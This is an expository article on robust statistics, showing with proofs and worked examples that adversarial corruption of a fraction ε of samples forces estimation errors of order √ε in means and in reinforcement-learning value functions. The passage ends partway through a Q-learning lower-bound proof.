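# Why corrupting a fraction ε of samples forces an error of order √ε in estimated means and value functions

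## Corrupted samples, means and value functions

Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that deals with data of which a part is wrong, whether through faulty sensors, copying errors or deliberate tampering. One of its basic results is a limit on accuracy. Suppose an adversary controls a fraction ε of the samples, with ε below one half, and the statistician knows only one thing about the clean data: their variance is at most σ². Then for every method of estimating the mean there is some case in which the error is at least a constant times σ√ε, and collecting more data does not help. A similar limit holds in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act. There the quantity to estimate is a value function, a forecast of total future reward, and the unavoidable error is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ), where γ is the number below one by which each later reward is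 multiplied. With c for a fixed positive constant (a different one in each case):

error in a mean ≥ c·σ√ε

error in a value function ≥ c·σ√ε / (1−γ)

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives a lower bound of order √ε on the error in estimated means, and *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) proves one for value functions. The second paper's abstract gives the corruption term as order ε because it measures squared error, which corresponds to an error of order √ε.

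Because the unavoidable error scales with √ε, making it ten times smaller requires corruption to be a hundred times rarer. Ignoring the constant, corrupting 1% of samples forces an error of 0.1σ, and corrupting 0.01% still forces an error of 0.01σ.

### One bad number in ten

The measurements 9, 11, 10, 8, 12, 10, 9, 11, 10 and 10 have an average of 10. If someone changes the last one to 1,000, the average becomes 109, which is far from all ten entries. If they change it to 10,000, the average becomes 1,009. Changing one of ten entries moves the average by a tenth as much, so someone who can change a single entry by any amount can give the average any value. The median, the middle value when the numbers are sorted, stays at 10 in both cases.

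The obvious repair, deleting the 1,000, works here because the other nine numbers lie close together. The usual measure of that closeness is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The original ten numbers have a variance of 1.2 and a standard deviation, its square root, of about 1.1. But clean data with bounded variance can still include rare, large values that account for much of the mean. An extreme entry may therefore be corrupted or genuine, and the data alone can't show which. For this reason, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, most robust estimation is impossible without some assumption about the clean data.

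### What the adversary sees and chooses

In Huber contamination, an adversary chooses a distribution Q, and each sample comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1−ε and from Q with probability ε. The observed samples are therefore independent draws from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ. Under the definition in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), the adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P and of the algorithm that will process the data. The adversary does not see the drawn samples and cannot choose which of them are corrupted.

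Strong contamination lifts these restrictions. The adversary inspects the whole clean sample, removes up to a fraction ε of it and puts arbitrary values in the gaps. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Lecture 15*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, add that this adversary knows the algorithm and has unlimited computing power. They see in it a natural model of data poisoning, in which an attacker reads a training set and plants malicious entries. (They also give "Huber contamination" as a second name for the strong model, against the usage of most other authors.)

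With ε at 10%, a strong adversary changes exactly one of the ten measurements and can choose which one. It could replace the 12 with an 8, which lowers the average to 9.6 and leaves no outlier. With a Huber adversary and the same ε, the coin determines which measurements are corrupted, so there is a 35% chance that none are and a 7% chance that three or more are.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, describe strong contamination as strictly stronger than Huber's. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, list five models, of which Huber's is the most restrictive and the strong one the most general. A proof that Huber's adversary can force some error therefore also applies to the strong adversary. A guarantee against the strong adversary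 applies to Huber's as well, provided it allows for somewhat more corrupted samples than Huber's model produces on average.

Both models require ε < 1/2, because an adversary who corrupts half the samples could turn data from either of two distributions into the same equal mixture of the two. No method could then tell which distribution the clean samples came from.

The mixture model dates from Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), which wrote the distribution of the data as F = (1−ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution and H is an unknown contaminating distribution. The model describes normal observations of which a fraction ε suffer "gross errors". Huber credited John Tukey with asking, a few years earlier, what happens when the true distribution departs slightly from the normal one. The answer was that the sample mean may then have "a catastrophically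 bad performance". Hampel's *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992) calls the article the founding paper of the stability theory of statistical procedures. Huber's central problem was easier than the one behind the √ε limit, because his clean data were normal and his main result concerned symmetric H, which cannot shift an estimate to one side.

### Distance between distributions and the best possible error

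To prove that an adversary can hide something, we need to measure how much the adversary has to change. The standard measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.51 is 0.01, because their probabilities of heads differ by 0.01 and no event differs by more. Equivalently, as Bahng and Zhang illustrate with such a pair of coins, we can toss both together so that the results disagree only once in a hundred tosses on average. Someone who is allowed to alter 1% of the tosses can therefore pass the fair coin off as the biased one.

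The distance measures how often samples differ and ignores how far apart they are. For example, a quantity that is always 0 and one that is 0 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 otherwise are also at distance 0.01, but their means are 0 and 10. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make the gap between the means arbitrarily large, so no estimator can guarantee a finite error when the clean distribution can be anything. A bound on the variance limits this gap. The second quantity has a variance of 9,900, so a bound of σ² = 1, for example, rules it out. The proof of the limit determines how far apart two means can still be under such a bound when an adversary can corrupt both distributions into the same observed one.

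An estimator is any rule that turns a data set into a guess at the unknown quantity. The average is one and the median another; the trimmed mean (an average taken after extreme values have gone or been pulled in) and the median of means (the median of several group averages) are two that come up often in this field. To find the minimax error, take each estimator in turn and look for the clean distribution and the adversary that hurt it most. Then pick the estimator whose worst case is mildest:

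minimax error = min over estimators of ( max over clean distributions and adversaries of the error )

A lower bound is an error that no estimator can beat in the worst case, and an upper bound is an error that some estimator provably does not exceed. When both bounds have the same order in ε, the minimax error grows at that order too.

In these statements, "error" usually means an error that occurs with at least some stated probability, rather than the average error. Under Huber contamination, a very unlucky run of coin flips can corrupt most of the sample. Bateni and Dalalyan proved that this remote possibility alone makes the worst-case average error infinite when the unknown quantity may lie anywhere. Maity and Mitra therefore state their lower bound for value functions in terms of probability. For any estimator, the worst-case error is at least cσ√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least one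 half.

A minimax lower bound limits what anyone can guarantee, but it does not predict the error on a typical data set with 1% bad entries. Bateni and Dalalyan give the example of an election poll in which some participants hide their true opinion. If the hidden opinions happen to favour all candidates about equally, the poll will be nearly right, but nobody can verify this from the poll. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* acknowledges that assuming a worst-case adversary may be slightly more pessimistic than necessary, but defends the assumption because methods that withstand such an adversary work against every kind of corruption of the same extent. Bahng and Zhang point out that the same mathematics applies without an adversary, when a statistician's assumed family of distributions is slightly wrong. The worst case also depends on which clean distributions are allowed, and narrower assumptions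 can reduce the minimax error.

### Value functions

Reinforcement learning adds time to the problem. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. Suppose a machine is either fresh or worn, and each day its owner either runs it or repairs it. Running a fresh machine earns 10 on average and leaves it worn. Running a worn machine earns 4 on average, and it stays worn. A repair earns nothing and makes the machine fresh by the next day. The next state is certain in this example, but in general it is random. Earnings fluctuate around these averages with a variance of at most σ².

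A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always run". Its value function gives, for each starting state, the expected sum of all future rewards, with the reward t days ahead multiplied by γ to the power t:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here E is the expected value and R(s,a) is the mean reward of action a in state s. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a worn machine under "always run" is worth 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1−0.9) = 40. A fresh one is worth 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46.

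The Q-function gives the same kind of sum for a state together with a first action, after which the policy takes over. For the worn machine, running first is worth 40, while repairing first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 46 = 41.4. So "always run" is not the best policy, which the value function does not show directly. The Q-function of the best policy, written Q*, is a common target of learning because anyone who knows it can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q* in each state. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, proved that the same limit, of order σ√ε/(1−γ), applies to estimates of Q*.

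Corruption enters these sums through the rewards. Suppose false reports raise the estimated earnings of a worn machine from 4 to 4.1. The estimated value under "always run" then rises from 40 to 41. The error grows from 0.1 to 1 because it enters the sum every day, and its discounted copies add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10 times the original. This multiplier is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100. True values grow with the horizon too, so the relative error is 2.5% in both the mean and the value.

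In Maity and Mitra's work on Q*, a biased coin flip decides at each step whether the learner receives the true reward or a false one. This is Huber contamination, except that the adversary may choose the false reward based on everything that has happened so far. The learner still sees the true next state. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) also lets the adversary falsify the observed next state.

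### Sampling noise and corruption bias

Even clean data give a slightly wrong estimate, because a finite sample never mirrors its source exactly. Sampling noise of this kind shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Corruption adds a bias that does not shrink. A theorem in Maity and Mitra's paper on batching keeps the two apart: with M samples under Huber contamination, a version of the trimmed mean satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

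|estimate − true mean| ≤ C·σ·( √ε + √(log(8/δ)/M) )

where C is a constant. For σ = 1, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and without the factor C, the two terms come to:

| Samples (M) | Sampling noise | Corruption bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The terms are equal at about 500 samples. Beyond a few thousand, more data of the same quality barely reduce the error, and the money would be better spent on lowering ε. Huber had already remarked that contamination does harm mainly in large samples; in small ones, the noise outweighs its effects. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses the term "price of robustness" for the part of the minimax error that corruption adds.

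The bias persists only if the adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the samples. If ten entries are bad and the data set keeps growing, that fraction shrinks, and the minimum error shrinks with it. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, studied agents that learn Q* together through a central server, where an adversary controls a fraction ε of the agents rather than of the samples. Each honest agent condenses its own T samples before it reports, so honest reports lie closer together as T grows, and a false report must lie closer to them to pass as honest. The error from corruption is then of order ε/√T, ignoring logarithms and how often agents visit each state, and it disappears as every honest agent gathers more data. The rewards in this setting are bounded, which helps explain why the error scales with ε rather than √ε. If an adversary instead corrupts a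 constant share of every agent's samples, more data does not remove the error, because the honest agents' own averages are already biased.

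## The proof for a mean

The proof constructs two clean distributions with different means that an adversary can corrupt into the same observed distribution. Nobody can tell from the corrupted data which mean is right, so every estimate is wrong in at least one of the two cases. The means are as far apart as the variance bound permits, which is order σ√ε, so no estimator can guarantee an error below that order.

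### When two distributions can look alike

Start with Huber contamination. Let P₁ and P₂ be two clean distributions with densities p₁ and p₂. (For distributions on a few separate values, read "probability" for "density" and "sum" for "integral".) The adversary needs contaminating distributions Q₁ and Q₂ that lead to one and the same observed distribution R:

R = (1−ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1−ε)P₂ + εQ₂

Mixing in Q₁ can only add probability to what P₁ already contributes. The density of R is therefore at least (1−ε)p₁ everywhere. By the same reasoning it is at least (1−ε)p₂ everywhere, so it is at least 1−ε times the larger of the two densities. The total probability under R is one, which gives

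1 ≥ (1−ε) ∫ max(p₁, p₂)

The integral depends only on the total variation distance, TV for short. At each point, the larger and the smaller density add up to p₁ + p₂, and the integral of that sum is 2. They differ by |p₁ − p₂|, and the integral of that difference is 2·TV. The integral of the larger density is half the total of these two numbers, 1 + TV. Putting this into the inequality and solving for TV gives

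TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1−ε)

So this condition is necessary for the adversary to succeed. It is also sufficient. When it holds, (1−ε)·max(p₁, p₂) integrates to at most one, and the adversary can add any remaining probability anywhere, as long as it is the same place in both cases, to get R. The contamination Q₁ is then (R − (1−ε)P₁)/ε, which is never negative and has total probability one, so it is a distribution. The same argument applies to Q₂. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* contains this construction in its supplement, in which the adversary contaminates each distribution with the part by which the other exceeds it.

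For ε = 1%, the threshold is 1/99, or about 0.0101. As ε approaches one half, the threshold approaches 1, the largest possible distance, which is consistent with the requirement that ε be below one half.

Under strong contamination the threshold is 2ε, because the adversary can now remove samples as well as add them and can therefore move both distributions towards the same distribution. The equal mixture of P₁ and P₂ lies at half their distance from each. Altering a fraction ε of the samples covers a distance of ε, as with the two coins in the introduction, so the adversary can reach the mixture from either one if P₁ and P₂ are at most 2ε apart. (In a finite sample, the number of alterations needed fluctuates around its average, so the adversary needs a distance slightly below 2ε, by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.) If the distance is more than 2ε, some event has probabilities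 under P₁ and P₂ that differ by more than 2ε. The adversary can shift the observed frequency of that event by at most ε in either case, so a large enough sample reveals which distribution was the source.

Huber's adversary also stays within distance ε of the clean distribution, as *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes. But because this adversary cannot remove anything, it can reach only some of the distributions within that distance. This is why ε/(1−ε) is smaller than 2ε for every ε below one half.

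### Building the pair

The next task is to push two means apart without exceeding the threshold. Write η for ε/(1−ε). The best use of so little probability is to put all of it on one distant value:

- P₊ takes the value +a with probability η and 0 otherwise.
- P₋ takes the value −a with probability η and 0 otherwise.

The two distributions differ only in where they place the probability η, so their total variation distance is η, exactly what Huber's adversary can hide. Both have the same variance, the average square minus the square of the average:

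variance = ηa² − (ηa)² = η(1−η)a²

Setting this equal to σ² gives a = σ/√(η(1−η)). The mean of P₊ is ηa, which equals σ√(η/(1−η)). Since 1−η = (1−2ε)/(1−ε), the ratio η/(1−η) simplifies to ε/(1−2ε), and the two means are

+σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) and −σ√(ε/(1−2ε))

If the clean distribution is P₊, the adversary sets every fake sample to −a. If it is P₋, the adversary sets them all to +a. Genuine outliers make up a share (1−ε)η = ε of the data, and fake ones also make up a share ε. In both cases, the observed distribution puts probability ε on +a, ε on −a and 1−2ε on 0.

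The square root comes from a trade-off between how rare the distant value is and how distant it can be. Take σ = 1 and ε = 1%. At a = 5, the variance bound allows the distant value a probability of about 4%, but the adversary can disguise only about 1%, so the mean is about 0.05. At a = 20, the variance bound allows only 0.25%, and the mean is again about 0.05. At a = 10, both limits are about 1%, and the mean is about 0.10. In general, a value with probability ε can lie about σ/√ε from the rest, which shifts the mean by about σ√ε. If the clean data are known to have thinner tails, such distant values must be rarer. For normal data, the unavoidable error is only of order ε, and *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives efficient algorithms that reach it in many dimensions.

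### One per cent of corruption

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, η is 1/99 and a is 10.0005, or about 10. The learner sees 98% zeros, 1% at +10 and 1% at −10. The true mean is +0.101 if the +10s are genuine and the −10s are corrupted, and −0.101 if it is the other way around.

Suppose that, in its daily records, a trading strategy breaks even on 98 days in a hundred, gains 10 on one and loses 10 on the other. The strategy actually makes money if the losses are false entries, and loses money if the gains are. The average, the median and any symmetric trimmed mean of the records are all about zero, so each misses the true mean by about 0.101 in either case.

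The learner can detect the corruption because the observed data have a variance of 2.0, twice the maximum permitted for clean data. However, it cannot tell which outliers are fake. Deleting either the tens or the minus tens leaves a data set with an acceptable variance, and the data do not show which deletion is correct. Deleting both groups removes the genuine outliers along with the fake ones, and the average of what remains is zero.

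Quadrupling the corruption roughly doubles the means, and with them the error that the adversary can force:

| Corruption fraction (ε) | Position of the outliers | True mean | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | ±20.0 | ±0.050 | |
| 1% | ±10.0 | ±0.101 | 2.02 times |
| 4% | ±5.0 | ±0.209 | 2.06 times |
| 16% | ±2.5 | ±0.485 | 2.33 times |

The growth exceeds a factor of two because the denominator contains 1−2ε, which shrinks as ε increases. This term has little effect at ε = 1% but dominates near one half, and at ε = 49% the means are ±4.95.

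The proof also works for more realistic data than zeros and two other values. We can add independent noise from the same zero-mean distribution to every sample, clean or fake. The two corrupted distributions remain identical to each other, and the two means don't change. However, the noise counts toward the variance limit σ², which leaves less variance for the rare values. If ordinary noise accounts for half of σ² and the rare values for the other half, the means in the 1% example become ±0.071 instead of ±0.101. The data then look like a smooth hump around zero with a few stray points on either side at a distance of about 7.

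Knowing the exact variance, rather than only an upper bound, would not help either, because P₊ and P₋ both have variance σ².

### From one pair to every estimator

So far this shows that a few familiar estimators fail. The two-point method, which goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, extends the conclusion to all estimators. The two possible means are +m and −m, where m = σ√(ε/(1−2ε)).

1. Take any estimator and any sample size n. Whether the clean distribution is P₊ or P₋, the data are n independent draws from the same observed distribution. The estimate therefore has the same distribution in both cases.
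2. If the true mean is +m, the error is below m only when the estimate lies strictly between 0 and 2m.
3. If the true mean is −m, the error is below m only when the estimate lies strictly between −2m and 0.
4. These intervals do not overlap, so the probabilities of landing in them add up to at most one, and at least one of them is no more than one half.

So for at least one of the two clean distributions, the error is m or more with probability at least one half. The average error is also m or more for at least one of them, because any number x satisfies |x − m| + |x + m| ≥ 2m, and so the two average errors add up to at least 2m.

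No learner can keep the error below m with probability above one half in both cases. This pair cannot give a limit lower than one half, because a learner who chooses +m or −m by coin toss is exactly right half the time and off by 2m otherwise. A learner who always answers 0 is off by exactly m every time.

Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, presents the method as a reduction from estimation to testing. Anyone with an estimator can test between two candidate means by choosing the one closer to the estimate. If the estimate is always within half the gap of the true mean, the test is always right. So where no reliable test exists, no accurate estimator exists. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, proved a version that also covers pairs that the adversary can make similar but not identical. Let TV now be the distance between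 the two distributions of the whole data set. If TV is below 1−2δ, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than half the gap between the means with probability 1−δ. When the adversary can make the two distributions identical, TV is zero, so the result holds for every δ below one half.

The sample size n appears in the first step of the argument and then drops out. This makes the problem very different from ordinary estimation. With clean data from P₊ or P₋, the first non-zero value settles the question, and after 1,000 samples the chance of not having seen one is about 1 in 26,000. Rogers gives a general lower bound for clean data, in which any test between two distributions errs in the worse case with probability at least

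¼·e^(−nD)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence each sample provides on average. When D is positive, this bound falls exponentially as samples accumulate. Corruption makes the two observed distributions identical and so reduces D to zero. The millionth sample then provides as little evidence as the first.

More computing power does not help, because the argument covers every estimator, including those too slow to run in practice. Even a learner who knew σ, ε, both candidate distributions and the adversary's strategy would have to guess. Information from outside the data set would help. In the trading example, tracing a single entry of +10 back to a bank statement would settle the matter, because the mean is +0.101 if the entry is genuine and −0.101 if it is fake.

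### Why no pair does better

No other pair of distributions can force a larger error. In *Beyond Catoni*, Gupta, Hopkins and Price (2023) give a short proof of this, which they describe as folklore. Take any two distributions with variance at most σ² and total variation distance η. Draw X from one and Y from the other, coupled like the coins so that they differ with probability η. Let Δ be the difference between the two means, which is the average of X−Y.

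Only the cases in which X and Y differ contribute to Δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares, therefore gives

Δ² ≤ η·E[(X−Y)²]

The average square of X−Y is its variance plus Δ². The variance of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two variances, here 4σ². Hence

Δ² ≤ η(4σ² + Δ²)

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ 2σ√(η/(1−η))

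With η = ε/(1−ε), the right-hand side is 2σ√(ε/(1−2ε)). This equals the distance between the means of P₊ and P₋, so those means are as far apart as the variance bound permits.

The inequality also shows how a learner with unlimited data could reach the limit. Such a learner knows the observed distribution exactly and can list every clean distribution with variance at most σ² that an adversary could have turned into it. Any two distributions on the list could have led to the same data, so their means differ by at most 2σ√(ε/(1−2ε)). The midpoint of the range of listed means is then within half that distance of the truth. For Huber contamination and unlimited data, the minimax error is therefore exactly

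σ√(ε/(1−2ε))

The list is infinite, so this is a proof that the limit is attainable and not yet a practical method.

For strong contamination the same reasoning applies with η = 2ε. The minimax error in the limit of unlimited data is σ√(2ε/(1−2ε)), so the ability to remove genuine samples increases the error by a factor of exactly √2 at every ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the error rises from 0.101 to 0.143. In the corresponding pair, one distribution puts a probability of 2% on +7.14 and the other puts 2% on −7.14, and the adversary moves half of the genuine outliers to the opposite side. The learner again sees 98% zeros and 1% on each side, but this time the observed variance is 1.02, barely above the permitted 1, so the strong adversary also leaves fewer signs of interference.

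For small ε, these formulas reduce to an error of about Cσ√ε, where C is 1 under Huber contamination and √2 under strong contamination. In a problem from the University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2025), students must find a single C that is tight for an algorithm that works at all ε below one half. No fixed C gives an upper bound over that whole range, because the exact error divided by σ√ε grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

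Gupta and colleagues' main result on corruption covers data with several coordinates and variance at most σ² in every direction. Two alternatives are no longer the worst case, so for d coordinates they use d+1 clean distributions, whose means point towards the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. The adversary turns all of them into the same distribution centred at zero, so the learner has to guess among d+1 directions. This raises the unavoidable error by a factor of √(2d/(d+1)), up to corrections that vanish with ε. The factor is 1 in one dimension and 1.15 in two, and it never exceeds √2. A learner with unlimited data can therefore reduce the error from corruption to order σ√ε, even with thousands of coordinates. How many samples that takes, and whether a computer can do it efficiently, are separate questions.

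### Other pairs in the literature

Published proofs often use less extreme pairs of distributions, because any pair whose means differ by order σ√ε establishes the rate. In an appendix to *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) compare a symmetric distribution with a one-sided one. Both are 0 with probability 1−ε. Otherwise, the symmetric distribution takes the values +σ/√ε and −σ/√ε equally often, so its mean is 0. The one-sided distribution always takes +σ/√ε in that case, so its mean is σ√ε and its variance is σ²(1−ε), just under the limit.

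Turning one distribution into the other requires moving a probability of ε/2 from the negative value to the positive one, so their total variation distance is ε/2, not ε as the appendix states. The bound on the mean still holds, because a strong adversary can make any two distributions within distance 2ε indistinguishable. But the pair's distance is well below that limit. Its means differ by σ√ε, so it forces an error of only σ√ε/2, about a third of what a strong adversary can achieve.

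The two-sided pair also restores Gao and colleagues' bound on the loss from choosing badly. Their own pair does not prove it, because one choice is optimal under both distributions and a learner who always makes that choice loses nothing. The two-sided pair has means on either side of zero, so no choice is optimal under both.

Ma and colleagues use yet another pair on the same three values, chosen so that both variances are exactly σ². The first distribution takes the values +σ/√(2ε) and −σ/√(2ε) with probability ε each. The second shifts some of the probability from the negative to the positive value and adds a little from the middle, which moves the mean by σ√(ε/2). For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the pairs compare as follows:

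| Pair | Total variation distance | Gap between means | Error it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, for Huber contamination | 0.0101 | 0.202 | 0.101 |
| Two-sided, for strong contamination | 0.0200 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.0050 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.0051 | 0.071 | 0.035 |

All four errors scale with √ε. The largest is four times the smallest, which matters for estimating how much accuracy is lost at a given level of corruption, but not for proving the rate.

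### The modulus of continuity

Nothing in the overall plan of the proof is specific to means. For any unknown quantity one can ask how much it may differ between two permitted distributions that an adversary can merge. Statisticians call the answer the modulus of continuity. For a mean under Huber contamination it is

ω(ε) = the largest gap between the means of P₁ and P₂, over all permitted pairs with TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1−ε)

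For distributions with variance at most σ², the two-sided pair and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument together give the modulus ω(ε) = 2σ√(ε/(1−2ε)). With unlimited data, the minimax error is half the modulus, σ√(ε/(1−2ε)).

The idea comes from David Donoho and Richard Liu. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024) credits their work of 1987 and 1991 with a geometric interpretation of minimax rates through the modulus. Much of that work concerned clean data. Ma and colleagues describe the 1991 result as characterising the achievable error for linear functionals, a class of quantities that includes the mean, in terms of Hellinger distance. This is another measure of how different two distributions are, and it suits large numbers of independent samples. For n clean samples, two distributions remain hard to tell apart only if their Hellinger distance is at most of order 1/√n, so the modulus shrinks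 as data accumulate. Under contamination, the permitted distance depends only on ε, so the same geometry gives an error that more data does not reduce. Donoho and Liu also studied robustness in a 1988 paper, which *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) cites as an early use of the modulus for that purpose.

Chen, Gao and Ren put the principle into the form used here, with the threshold ε/(1−ε), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*. Let M(0) be the minimax rate for clean data. Their theorem states that under Huber contamination the minimax rate is at least of the order of

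max( M(0), ω(ε) )

The proof merges the two distributions that attain the modulus and then applies Le Cam's argument, as above. The theorem gives only a lower bound, but the paper also gives estimators that match the bound for the problems it treats. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes this maximum as a unified expression for minimax rates in robust estimation.

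One of the paper's applications, sparse principal component analysis, shows what the general form adds. The task is to find the few variables that drive the main directions of variation in normally distributed data. The squared error from corruption is of order ε²/λ², where λ is the strength of the pattern. When the pattern is weak, rotating its direction barely changes the distribution of the data. An adversary who corrupts a small fraction of the samples can therefore hide a large rotation, so the modulus is large.

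The maximum also determines how many bad samples a data set can contain before corruption causes more error than ordinary sampling noise. Chen, Gao and Ren define this tolerance as the largest ε for which ω(ε) does not exceed M(0). For a mean with bounded variance, M(0) is of order σ/√n and ω(ε) is of order σ√ε, so the two are equal when ε is about 1/n. That is a small, fixed number of corrupted samples, whether the data set has a thousand entries or a billion. If the clean data are normal, the tolerable number grows like √n.

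## The proof for a value function

A lower bound for a mean becomes a lower bound for a value function through a process with only one state and one action. Each step pays a reward from the same distribution, with mean R, and leads back to the same state. The value of that state is therefore

V = R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ)

An adversary who can make two reward distributions look identical also hides the difference between their values, which is 1/(1−γ) times the difference between their means.

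### A value of +10 or −10

In the trading records from the proof for a mean, σ = 1, ε = 1%, and the true daily mean is either +0.101 or −0.101. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, the strategy's value is about +10.1 or −10.1. Someone committed to running the strategy forever should refuse any offer below 10.1 for it if the value is positive, and pay up to 10.1 to get out of it if the value is negative.

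No method of estimating values can avoid this. Suppose an estimator kept its error below 10.1 with probability above one half in both cases. Multiplying its output by 1−γ = 0.01 would give an estimate of the mean with an error below 0.101, again with probability above one half in both cases, and the proof for a mean rules that out. So for every estimator and any amount of data, there is a case in which the error is at least

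σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) / (1−γ)

with probability at least one half. For σ = 1 and ε = 1%, this comes to:

| Discount factor (γ) | Effective horizon | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±0.101 |
| 0.9 | 10 | ±1.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 | ±10.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | ±101 |

The uncertainty about a single day's reward is the same in every row. Only the number of days that count towards the value changes.

The conversion works for any lower bound on the error in estimating a mean, whatever the kind of corruption. Maity and Mitra use it for agents that learn together, to prove that corrupted agents force an error of order ε/√T, where T is the number of samples per agent.

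### Why a larger process is no worse

With unlimited data and Huber contamination of the rewards alone, having more states in the process does not let the adversary force a larger error, as measured at the state where the error is largest.

Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities and has estimated every mean reward to within m. The value of a state is its mean reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. If e is the largest error in any value, then

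e ≤ m + γe, and so e ≤ m/(1−γ)

The same inequality holds for Q*, the Q-function of the best policy. Its formula uses the highest Q* value in the next state instead of an average under a fixed policy, but when several numbers change, their maximum changes by no more than the largest of those changes.

With unlimited data on every state and action, the learner knows the transitions. If the adversary uses one fixed distribution for each state and action, the learner can also find each mean reward to within σ√(ε/(1−2ε)), by the midpoint method from the proof for a mean. The error in any value is then at most σ√(ε/(1−2ε))/(1−γ). The one-state process forces an error of exactly this size, so it is the worst case under these conditions.

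### The two published theorems

In their 2025 paper, Maity and Mitra study temporal-difference learning. This family of methods estimates the value function of a fixed policy by repeatedly moving each state's estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Their Theorem 4 covers every estimator, including those that work in some other way. Let ρ² be the variance bound on the rewards. For any estimator that uses T samples, there are a process and an adversary for which

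P( error ≥ c·ρ√ε/(1−γ) ) ≥ 1/2

where c is a fixed positive constant and the error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true value functions, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all states.

The second theorem is Theorem 3 of Maity and Mitra's paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It concerns Q-learning, which estimates Q* by moving each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The theorem gives a bound of the same order, with σ in place of ρ, on the largest error over all states and actions. The bound holds with probability at least 1/4 instead of 1/2. Both proofs use the same pair of reward distributions and arrive at c = 1/8, so the probabilities differ only because of the last step.

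### The proof in the Q-learning paper

Appendix D of the Q-learning paper starts from two processes, each with one state and one action. In the slides for their talk, Maity and Mitra call them World 1 and World 2. In World 1, the true reward is occasionally +σ/√ε and otherwise 0. In World 2, it is occasionally −σ/√ε and otherwise 0. The adversary uses a different distribution of fake rewards in each world:

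| Reward | True, World 1 | Fake, World 1 | True, World 2 | Fake, World 2 | Observed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +σ/√ε | ε/(4(1−ε)) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | ε/2 |
| 0 | the rest | 1/4 | the rest | 1/4 | 1−ε |
| −σ/√ε | 0 | 1/2 | ε/(4(1−ε)) | 1/4 | ε/2 |

We can check the last column for the positive reward. In World 1, true rewards make up a share 1−ε of the data and contribute (1−ε) × ε/(4(1−ε)) = ε/4 to the probability of observing it. Fake rewards contribute ε × 1/4 = ε/4, for a total of ε/2. In World 2, only fake rewards are positive, and they contribute ε × 1/2, which is also ε/2.

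Multiplying the size of the rare reward by its probability gives the true means, +B and −B, where

B = σ√ε / (4(1−ε))

The variance of the true rewards is at most σ²/(4(1−ε)), which is less than half of σ² because ε is below one half. The rewards therefore satisfy the variance bound with room to spare. Dividing the means by 1−γ gives the two values of Q*, and the gap between them is

2B/(1−γ) = σ√ε / (2(1−ε)(1−γ)) ≥ 0.5·σ√ε/(1−γ)

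What remains is to show that every estimator fails in one of the worlds. Take any estimate of the mean reward, and call it a miss if it is more than B/2 from the truth. An estimate that is not a miss in World 1 lies within B/2 of +B, so the same number would be a miss in World 2, where the truth is −B. Let A be the event that the estimate is more than B/2 from +B. Then

P₁(miss) + P₂(miss) ≥ P₁(A) + P₂(not A)

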